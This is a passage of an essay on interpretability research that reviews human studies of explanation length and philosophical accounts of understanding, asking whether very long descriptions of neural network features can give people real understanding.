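Both studies varied the number of rules (from 2 to 10), the number of items in each rule's outcome (2 or 5), how often each condition recurred, and the number of new concepts. A new concept is a combination of conditions that appears in several rules, such as "checking the news or coughing". The researchers either wrote it out each time or gave it a name, such as "windy", on a line of its own and then used the name. These are the extra seconds people took to answer correctly:

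| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 and 3.3 | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| One more item in each outcome | 1.3 and 1.7 | 1.6 and 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 and 4.6 | 5.9 and 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 15.3 and 11.8 | 7.9 and 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 and 2.1 | 0.9 and 1.9 |

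(The first figure in each cell is for meals and the second for medicines.)

New concepts slowed people much more than extra lines did. In the 2019 study, one new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. Repetition had the weakest effect in that study, and it may have been due to chance. The effects of extra lines and items are less certain than those of new concepts. They were statistically significant in only one version of the 2019 study, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which one.

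Names didn't help participants, though both teams had expected them to. A name that appears often enough in the rules makes them shorter, which lowers the number of bits. But a participant who read the word "windy" had to look at another line to find out what it meant. Every question also had a new alien with new rules, so nobody could learn a name and benefit from it later. Someone who used one description on hundreds of texts might well prefer the names.

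Accuracy changed much less than speed. Lage and colleagues found that no change to the rules significantly affected it. In the 2018 study, accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points for meals and 1.7 for medicines with each extra line of the rules, and rose by 2.2 and 4.3 points with each new concept. (The paper describes these figures as logistic regression weights, but they fit its p-values only if they are changes in the share of correct answers.) After correction for the number of tests, only the results for medicines are significant. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that new concepts may have made people slow down and think more carefully.

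These results come from careful readers. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people in the 2019 study. In pilot tests, accuracy was much lower when people had to answer quickly or within a time limit. Lage and colleagues therefore expect that whatever slowed people down in these experiments would make them less accurate under a time limit.

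Speed and accuracy also depended on the task. People were fastest at choosing a meal, the task closest to predicting a feature's activation from a label. They were least accurate, and usually slowest, when they had to work out whether a change in circumstances would change the answer. Researchers face a similar task when they want to know how a feature would respond to an edited text.

Not all the evidence favours short explanations. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Kulesza and others found that more complete explanations helped people understand how a recommendation system worked.

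### Seeing the whole formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a real model, unlike the experiment with the alien rules. The model predicted the price of a New York apartment as a weighted sum of the apartment's properties plus a constant. One version used two properties, floor area and number of bathrooms, and the other used eight. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predictions.

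The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those given a model saw its predictions for ten apartments and then guessed its predictions for new ones. The two versions of the model gave the same predictions for the ten ordinary test apartments, after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so only the length of the formula differed.

People who saw the two-property formula made the best guesses, and those who saw the eight-property formula made the worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. The eight weights described the model completely, so anyone who did the arithmetic would have got every prediction right. But most people won't multiply and add eight numbers in their heads, and the weights seem to have distracted them from what they had learned from the examples. A second experiment with 750 people gave the same result. The researchers had predicted that the short formula would be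 the easiest, but they hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

The longer formula in this experiment didn't predict better than the shorter one, but a longer description of a feature usually does. The experiment therefore shows that length is a disadvantage for readers, but not how much extra fidelity would make up for it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people catch its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. People who could see the weights, including the one that caused the mistake, corrected the price less than people who couldn't. This difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment, which included a note that the apartment was unusual. The weights may have distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. That would be a problem for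 anyone who reads a long description of a network to look for something odd.

### People who rate descriptions of neurons

Earlier studies usually showed human raters the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asked whether the description fitted them. This method can't reveal images that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, or images that activate it weakly and don't fit the description. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the correlation between a description and the neuron's activations across all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set.

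Their raters saw 15 images and an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle", with no information about the neuron. The researchers then compared the raters' answers with the neuron's activations. Having three people check every image would have cost about $600 per description, so the researchers used 90 images and two raters. They mostly chose images likely to affect the correlation a lot, based on the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept was present. They then weighted the answers to correct for this biased selection.

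The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so for a rare concept they would produce far more false alarms than correct detections. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to turn the answers into probabilities. If they assume that 1% of images contain the concept, one "yes" raises the probability for an image to 6%, and a second raises it to 31%.

They tested five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks. Each description counted as a single concept:

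| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted concepts, cut to one | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |

Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use language models to write descriptions, which can be detailed, but the two methods did no better overall than the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think these two methods focus on the strongest activations and produce descriptions that are too specific. Extra detail can lower the score if it excludes images that activate the neuron weakly.

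The weighted-concept method came first in both networks, but its lead over the runner-up is only slightly larger than the margin of error. The lead grows when the researchers combine the raters' answers with SigLIP's estimates, but SigLIP also helped to choose this method's concepts, so the combined scores favour the method.

The raters saw no descriptions with several concepts, because someone would have had to check every image for each concept. For those, the researchers used SigLIP alone:

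| Method and network | One concept | More concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted concepts from image labels, ResNet-50 | 0.179 | 0.292 (4.4 on average) |
| Weighted concepts from image labels, vision transformer | 0.270 | 0.324 (2.0 on average) |
| Weighted concepts from SigLIP, vision transformer | 0.297 | 0.349 (1.8 on average) |
| INVERT, ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.234 (3) |
| INVERT, vision transformer | 0.134 | 0.110 (3) |

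More concepts usually helped, but choosing them well could matter more. Clustered compositional explanations, which use up to 15 concepts per neuron, scored 0.151 on ResNet-50, while the best method with one concept scored 0.241.

Paying people to rate the longer descriptions wouldn't have shown whether people can use them, because no rater would have had to keep a whole description in mind. Raters would have looked for lobsters in one task and flutes in another, and a computer would have combined their answers into a weighted sum.

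### Longer explanations from language models

In other experiments, people read longer prose explanations that a language model gave for its answers to questions. These experiments show how people react to length, although the explanations are about the answers, not about anything inside the network.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read explanations of three lengths. Longer explanations made them more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compared having an explanation with having none and found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their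 accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Readers' confidence that they understand a feature after reading a long description is therefore weak evidence that they do.

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), which had 75 people in each group, longer explanations helped people judge a system's answers when the explanations were shown on a screen, but made their judgements worse when the explanations were read aloud, perhaps because a listener can't skim or look back. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) reports that people did best with medium-length explanations when the model was wrong, and that length made little difference when it was right. The study had only 24 participants and 15 questions, so the advantage of medium-length explanations could easily be noise.

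The content of the extra words may matter more than their number. According to *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students showed less understanding after longer replies from an AI tutor, but more after replies with concrete elaboration, even after accounting for length. The tutor may have written more when students were already confused, so this doesn't show that length caused the confusion. Experiments on feature descriptions could therefore compare adding an example with adding a sentence of definition.

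### Testing descriptions of features on people

Experiments on people have tested longer explanations of systems with at most ten rules or eight weights, while researchers have mostly tested long descriptions of features on language models. A language model can find a relevant phrase anywhere in a 500-token text, even if the text is badly written, as those from natural language autoencoders are late in training.

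*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes features in a small formal language, where "[:symbol 54:]" replaces a sentence about the sequence 54 in years, times and other numbers. These descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one standard method of writing labels in English, and language models scored the two about equally. In a user study, the formal descriptions also helped people build accurate ideas of what features do. But the formal language changes the format as well as the length, so the study doesn't show that brevity alone caused the benefit.

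*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts the simulation score to autoencoder features of image networks. In its user study, people described two features and then predicted activations themselves. The task suits this question, but the study was designed to validate the score, not to compare short descriptions with long ones.

A direct test could reuse the descriptions of up to 5, 20 and 80 words proposed earlier for a machine reader. For each feature, a participant would read one of the three descriptions, judge whether the feature is active in each of ten new texts, and rate their confidence. Five of the texts would activate the feature, some strongly and some weakly. The other five would include three near misses. Each participant would see descriptions of all three lengths, but never two of the same feature.

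The time limit should cover reading the description as well as judging the texts. At 240 words a minute, an 80-word description takes 20 seconds to read and a five-word one takes about one. Reading ten texts of 25 words each takes another 62 seconds. A limit of 90 seconds would leave about 8 seconds for all ten decisions with the long description, and about 26 with the short one. A second group with no limit would show whether people can use the long description at all.

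Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. One would get an 80-word description of a different feature, to show how well people do by guessing. The other would get a few example texts and no description, since people in Paulo and Belrose's test could often recognize a feature from examples alone. A language model would also answer the same questions from the same descriptions. If its accuracy kept rising up to 80 words while people's accuracy stopped rising at 20, even without a time limit, the words after the 20th would help only the model.

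Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 judgements at each length if they were all independent. Judgements by the same person or about the same feature aren't, so the experiment would need several times as many. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that their raters earned $12 an hour, and at that rate a 90-second judgement costs 30 cents. Collecting ten times as many judgements, or 12,500 at each of three lengths, both with and without a time limit, would cost roughly $22,500.

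## Whether a description as complex as the network gives understanding

That experiment could show how well people predict a feature's activity from 80 words, but it couldn't settle whether they understand the feature, because philosophers and machine learning researchers disagree about what understanding requires. Some of their arguments imply that a very long description gives little or no understanding, no matter how well it predicts the feature's activity.

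A made-up case makes their arguments easier to compare. Suppose a feature responds to forty unrelated things, including mentions of Socrates, dates in contracts and the names of knots, each with its own conditions and exceptions. An accurate description takes three pages, or about 1,500 words, and nobody can find a shorter one that predicts as well. At 12 bits per word, that is 18,000 bits, while the 768 weights that compute one feature of Pythia's transcoder take only 12,288 bits, at 16 bits each. This comparison slightly favors the weights, because they are useless without the activation vector that earlier layers supply. Still, the description is about as complex as the part of the network it describes.

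### Working through the whole description

One strict standard is that a person should be able to hold the whole model in mind at once. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls this simulatability. A person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters and, in "reasonable" time, step through every calculation behind the prediction. Applied to descriptions of features, the standard gives this argument:

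1. To understand a feature from a description, a person must be able to keep the whole description in mind and work out the feature's activity from it in reasonable time.
2. Nobody can do this with a very long description.
3. So nobody can understand a feature from a very long description.

Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits narrow the range of disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. No type of model meets the standard automatically, since a deep decision tree or a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Researchers still use the standard; *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them.

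A decision tree can be very large even though each prediction follows only one path through it, so Lipton suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction. Whether the three pages pass depends on which kind is required. At 240 words a minute, someone would need about six minutes to check a token against all forty entries. But if an index sorted the entries so that each yes-or-no question halved the number left, six questions would lead to the only entry that could apply. A person could then use the description in well under a minute, even though it would be as long as before.

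*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that no agreed test decides between the two kinds. Its own survey used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Someone with the index could do well on questions like these without having the whole description in mind.

Being able to simulate a feature isn't enough to understand it. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person could compute the feature's value from its 768 weights in a little over two hours. They would then know its value on one token but not what it responds to. Being able to simulate something may not be necessary for understanding it either, since Lipton notes that people aren't transparent in this sense, and we often say that we understand each other.

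### Memorizing and compressing

Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. On this view, the person with the weights lacks a short representation from which to produce that information. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorized an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial step. A logician remembers the rules and the general plan and can rebuild the rest.

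Someone who memorized the three pages would be in the student's position. If they forgot the entry about knots, the other 39 wouldn't help them recover it. But a reader who noticed that twenty of the entries were days of the week, deadly sins, wonders of the ancient world and so on could replace all twenty with "things that come in sevens" and rebuild most of them when needed. Sometimes the reader has to learn a new concept first. *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* describes mathematics as constructing better ways of thinking, which then lead to new concepts.

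By assumption, though, our feature has no such pattern. Wilkenfeld argues more generally that understanding has to be simpler than what it is about. A state of mind as complex as a very complicated thing wouldn't fit in a person's head, so nobody could be in that state, and it can't be what we mean when we say that someone understands the thing. This argument works for a whole network, but a person can memorize three pages with some effort. The case against the memorized description therefore rests on the example of the student.

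The account also only compares how well people understand something. Wilkenfeld allows that his six-year-old daughter has some understanding of why he was late from work when he tells her that a meeting ran long. His wife understands it better, because she can work out much more from the same fact. So the person who memorized the three pages may have some understanding of the feature, and if the description can't be shortened, nobody could get the same information from a shorter one.

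A stronger reason to prefer compression is that a long description can include coincidences. If the explainer worked from a few hundred texts, some of the forty entries might hold only for those texts, and a shorter description would better predict the feature's activity on new ones. Wilkenfeld sees this as the main benefit of compression. But researchers can find the coincidences by testing every entry on new texts. Any entry that keeps predicting correctly is probably a real part of what the feature does, even if it makes the description untidy.

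Some compressions don't help a reader. Logicians can build all of elementary logic from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, and the system is more compact than the usual ones but harder for people to use. Wilkenfeld counts a compression toward understanding only if a person could use it to recover the information. This condition explains why the weights, at two-thirds the size of the three pages, don't give a better understanding of the feature.

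### Proofs that nobody can read through

Mathematicians had a similar argument about length after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The written proof took 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. It also relied on about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody could check it without a computer.

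In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can check it themselves by reading through it. The computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem isn't surveyable, so he thought that accepting it meant accepting the result of an experiment as part of a proof. A reader can become convinced that the theorem is true without learning why.

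A three-page description of one feature is easy to survey, but descriptions of a whole layer are not. At three pages for each of Pythia's 32,768 transcoder features, they would fill 98,304 pages. Reading them would take about 3,400 hours, or 85 40-hour weeks, and by the end the reader would have forgotten nearly all of them.

*Proofs Versus Experiments* reports that critics of the four-colour proof objected to its apparent lack of structure, with more than a thousand separate cases, as well as to its length. The objection about structure applies even to the three pages. A reader can check every line and still not know why the feature responds to these forty things. A theorem might have a better proof that shows why it is true, and mathematicians have kept looking for one. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports a new proof that has given them important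 insights into graphs. But a polysemantic feature may have no deeper reason to find, if the network put forty things together only because it had too few dimensions to keep them apart. In that case, the one-sentence explanation for the list is the shortage of dimensions.

### Leaving things out

So far we have assumed that an accurate description has to cover everything the feature responds to. Scientists often explain things by leaving out details or even assuming something false. For example, the ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they didn't attract each other. According to Wilkenfeld, the philosopher Catherine Elgin takes this law as evidence that false assumptions can produce understanding, while Kareem Khalifa denies that the false parts contribute to it.

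In Wilkenfeld's summary of Michael Strevens's view, a good explanation of an event describes its causes but omits every detail that made no difference to whether the event happened. For example, Rasputin's killers poisoned him and then threw him into a river, where he drowned. The poison made no difference to his death, so a good explanation leaves it out.

The opposing view is that an explanation gets better with every detail of the mechanism, because each omission could make it wrong. The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan defend a weaker version, in which more details are better only if they are relevant to what the explanation is for. For example, an explanation of why a heart pumps blood doesn't need to include the heart's colour.

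This makes the two sides closer than they look, because both would keep the details that matter to the question. One line of the description fully explains why our feature was active on the word "Socrates" in one sentence, because the other 39 entries made no difference there. But if we ask when the feature is active in general, all 40 entries make a difference, and neither Strevens nor Craver and Kaplan would let us drop any of them. A one-sentence label can therefore explain a single activation well and still describe the feature badly.

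Someone might still defend the label as an idealization, like the gas law. How reasonable this is depends on how much activity it omits. Here is how much of the feature's activity a description would cover if it mentioned only the most common entries:

| How often the feature responds to each thing | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often for all forty | 12.5% | 25% |
| The second half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on | 53% | 68% |
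| Each half as often as the one before | 97% | 99.9% |

In the last row, five entries are a good approximation, and a reader who wants more can add the rest in order of importance. In the first row, five entries are only a small part of the list. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes a similar point about games. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe unbeatably, although it has 255,168 possible games. Playing Go well takes so many rules that nobody knows the number, and the rules left out of any small set still matter a great deal.

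A gas is unusually easy to summarize because its atoms are identical and interchangeable, and none retains a long record of its past, so a few quantities such as temperature and pressure can predict a lot about it. Socrates and the names of knots aren't interchangeable in this way. Physicists also know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, such as at high pressure, but a label for a polysemantic feature usually doesn't indicate when it will fail.

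### Understanding one part at a time

On one view, a long description can still give understanding, as long as a person can understand each part and how the parts fit together. Engineers don't keep a program of a million lines in mind. When they need a function, they read what it takes in and what it returns, and trust it without reading the code inside. Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

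Each part of the description has to be short enough to understand, and it has to mean the same thing whatever surrounds it. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who saw only a positive weight could wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

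The rule for combining the parts also has to be simple. If our feature is active whenever at least one of the forty entries applies, the reader can consider each entry separately. If the presence of a contract changes how the feature responds to Socrates, the reader has to consider pairs of entries, of which there are 780. Ayonrinde and colleagues' requirement for autoencoder features rules out this kind of interaction.

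The parts also have to be reliable enough to use without looking inside them. Suppose each feature's description is right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. On a typical token, 32 of Pythia's transcoder features are active, and the chance that all 32 descriptions are right is 19%. An engineer would consider a function broken if it returned the wrong answer 5% of the time, and very few feature descriptions are even that accurate.

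The three-page description could meet all these conditions. Its entries average 37 words, each can be understood on its own, and "active on any of these" is a simple way to combine them. A person who worked through it could fairly claim to understand what the feature responds to, and simulatability seems too strict a standard if it rules this out.

The forty entries still lack something the program has, because an engineer can usually say what each of its functions is for and why the program needs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lasting human wish to grasp "how things hang together", and *Compressing Graphs* (2023) combines compression with the idea that what we understand has a connected structure, like a graph. The forty entries have almost no connections to one another. Any they have probably lie outside the feature, in how later layers use its activity together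 with that of other features to tell Socrates from a knot. So even a reader who understood every entry perfectly might need a description of other features to make sense of this one.

For a whole network, the parts would also have to be divided among people. Mathematicians did this with the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over hundreds of papers. Experts have read and accepted the parts, but when they declared the proof complete, nobody had read all of it. One could say that the community understands the proof although no member does. Wilkenfeld mentions that institutions might understand things but leaves the question open.

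### Understanding how the network was made

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that researchers will find a compact description of a trained network, and suggest understanding how it learned instead. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A network that does as well as people on a wide range of tasks has to store a huge number of facts about the world.
2. Most of these facts can't be compressed.
3. So far, at least, meaningful understanding has required a compact description.
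4. So the trained network may be impossible to understand, but the code that produced it isn't, because it fits in a few pages.

They support the second premise with the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, and people know similar things about perhaps 30,000 kinds of object. They also report that researchers couldn't easily compress networks trained on the ImageNet photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand even these compressed networks.

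The code consists of an architecture (how the layers connect), an objective (the error that training reduces) and a learning rule (how the weights change after each example). Lillicrap and Kording think knowing the code counts as real understanding because people can act on it. Someone who knows it can change it and train a new network for a different task. The trained weights alone have little use beyond the original task.

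The recipe does help with our feature, because the objective and the limited number of dimensions together make it unsurprising that a feature responds to a jumble of things. But a reader can't learn from them which forty things this feature responds to, and a second network trained with the same code from different random starting weights might well combine different ones. Someone who wants to know whether this feature responds to a particular contract still needs the three pages.

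Lipton is also less confident that anyone understands the recipe. He calls a learning method transparent if we can prove things about what it will produce, as we can for linear models, and says that deep learning isn't transparent. Researchers can write the training code and still fail to predict what the network will learn. Both papers are several years old, but the difficulty remains, since researchers wouldn't need to look for features if they could work them out from the training code.

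The third premise is the weakest. An English dictionary is full of facts that nobody can compress, yet anyone who knows the alphabet understands how to use one. Similarly, the facts a network stores may be incompressible while its way of storing and looking them up is simple. Lillicrap and Kording partly allow for this by dividing a description into compact principles and incompressible data, though they place the principles in learning rather than in the trained network. The hand-written curve detectors in InceptionV1, which came after their paper, show that some of the principles are in the trained network too. They also come close to a test that Lillicrap and Kording propose, whether researchers have a language good enough to write a working network without training it.

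### What makes one explanation better than another

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for a list of properties, which they call explanatory virtues, that make an explanation of a network more likely to be true. Before comparing explanations, they require each one to be about the network itself, to refer to real things inside it, to give a step-by-step causal account, and to make testable predictions. These are the virtues that matter most for our case:

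| Virtue | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the data it was fitted to |
| Fruitfulness | How probable it makes new data |
| Simplicity | How few entities, how few bits, or how short a program it needs |
| Co-explanation | How much it gains by treating observations together rather than one at a time |
| Hard to vary | Whether small changes would make it worse |
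| Lawfulness | Whether it appeals to general principles |

They test the list on what they call the straightforward explanation, a complete record of the network's calculations on an input. It is valid and perfectly accurate, but it compresses nothing, appeals to no general principle and treats every input separately. They conclude that it isn't a good explanation, which answers this section's question at least for descriptions that copy the network exactly.

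The three pages are a harder case because they are more accurate than the label "mentions of Socrates" but less simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that these virtues can conflict. They recommend looking for explanations that can't be improved in one without getting worse in the other, and letting researchers choose among them according to their needs. Both the label and the three pages could qualify, so the virtues don't determine which is preferable.

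Which explanation is simpler depends on how we measure simplicity. The three pages are much simpler if we count entities, because they have forty entries and the feature's own calculation has 768 weights. But the weights are simpler if we count bits, since they take 12,288 bits and the three pages take 18,000. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and say that interpretability researchers still lack a good definition of simplicity.

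"Hard to vary" comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who wanted to rule out explanations that people can patch whenever a prediction fails. A list is very easy to patch. If the feature turns out to respond to lighthouses, the explainer adds a forty-first entry and nothing else has to change. But the formal definition is more lenient than the idea behind it. An explanation E counts as hard to vary if no small edit would raise

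log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

When both terms are measured in bits, this is the description-length calculation with the sign reversed. A list seems to satisfy the definition if every entry saves more bits of corrections than it takes to state and no worthwhile entry is missing. A long, patched-together list can therefore qualify if it covers enough text.

The list does worse on the other virtues. Its first forty entries don't help anyone predict the lighthouses, so the list isn't fruitful beyond the kinds of text it already covers. It also appeals to no general law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to a biologist naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. That seems a fair comparison for the three pages, although the biologist does have some knowledge of the beetles.

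Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, judges understanding on two separate scales, accuracy and intelligibility, where intelligibility includes what a person can do with a description. The three pages are more accurate but less intelligible than the label. Without a fixed way to weigh accuracy against intelligibility, there may be no fact about which gives more understanding overall.

### Asking a language model that has read it

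A person could also give the three pages to a language model and ask it questions. If the model's answer was that the feature is inactive on "Thursday" in a recipe, the person would learn something about the feature, just as we learn from a doctor which drugs are unsafe to combine. This is knowledge by testimony, which isn't understanding by itself. Wilkenfeld says that simply knowing whom to ask doesn't count as understanding, because the compressed representation is in someone else's head.

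But he doesn't want to say that scientists who need computers understand nothing. A scientist may know what kind of result to expect, know the theory well enough to set up the calculation, and remember what earlier calculations showed. We would still say that such a scientist understood the subject if the computer froze. Someone who only knows how to start the program doesn't understand much.

This suggests testing the person who has been questioning the language model by taking the model away, showing them new texts, and asking whether the feature is active. If they do no better than before they started, they have been relying on testimony. If they do well, they must have formed a shorter description of their own from the answers. For our feature, they would probably remember the most common entries and have a sense that the rest are unrelated. They could measure their progress by guessing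 each answer before the language model gives it.

What counts as understanding may also depend on the purpose. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, gives the examples of a doctor who uses AI to understand one patient's symptoms and a climate scientist who uses it to understand changes in the number of typhoons, and suggests that the two may need different philosophical accounts. Someone who asks about a single activation and someone who asks about the whole feature may also need different accounts.

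A language model's answers about a three-page description may be unreliable, because the model can misread the description or answer from its general knowledge. Mathematicians handle a similar problem by having programs check proofs that are too long for people to check. Gonthier, for example, produced a formal proof of the four-colour theorem that a separate program can verify. A proof checker applies fixed rules, so it is much easier to trust than a language model's reading of English. But anyone can check a claim about a single text by running the network on it and looking at the feature's activation.

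Running the network gives the exact answer for any single text, so there is little point in asking the language model about one. The language model is more useful for questions about many texts, such as whether the feature ever responds to medical terms or what its contract entries have in common, which no single run of the network can answer. The person also depends most on the language model for these questions, because a few test runs can't confirm that its answer is right for every text, though they can reveal an error.

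### Uses that don't need understanding

A description that nobody can grasp may still be worth having. Lipton notes that a medical model can help a doctor by showing similar past cases, even if this reveals nothing about how the model works. Wilkenfeld rejects the suggestion that understanding is simply useful knowledge, because someone who understands can apply what they know to new cases. If he is right, a description can be useful without giving understanding, and researchers should judge the two separately.

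Search is the simplest use. With 98,304 pages of descriptions for one layer, someone who wanted the features that respond to passwords could find every page containing the word in a second or two. They could also run the network on texts about passwords and record the active features, including those whose descriptions don't mention passwords. Searching the descriptions is better when they don't know exactly what they are looking for, because they can browse the results and notice entries they wouldn't have thought to test.

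A computer can also check a long description, since each entry is a separate claim. Huang and colleagues tested each label on 20 words or phrases. The same test on forty entries would take 800 sentences, and a computer could run the test without anyone reading the whole description. It could then mark the entries that failed, and a person would only have to read those.

The extra length can prevent mistakes in editing. Suppose a developer wants to switch the feature off because one of the forty things is instructions for picking locks. If the label mentions only lock-picking, the developer has no reason to expect side effects. The three pages list 39 other kinds of text that the change might affect, so the developer can compare the model's output on each before and after. They would need that comparison even with a perfect list, since the list covers only what activates the feature.
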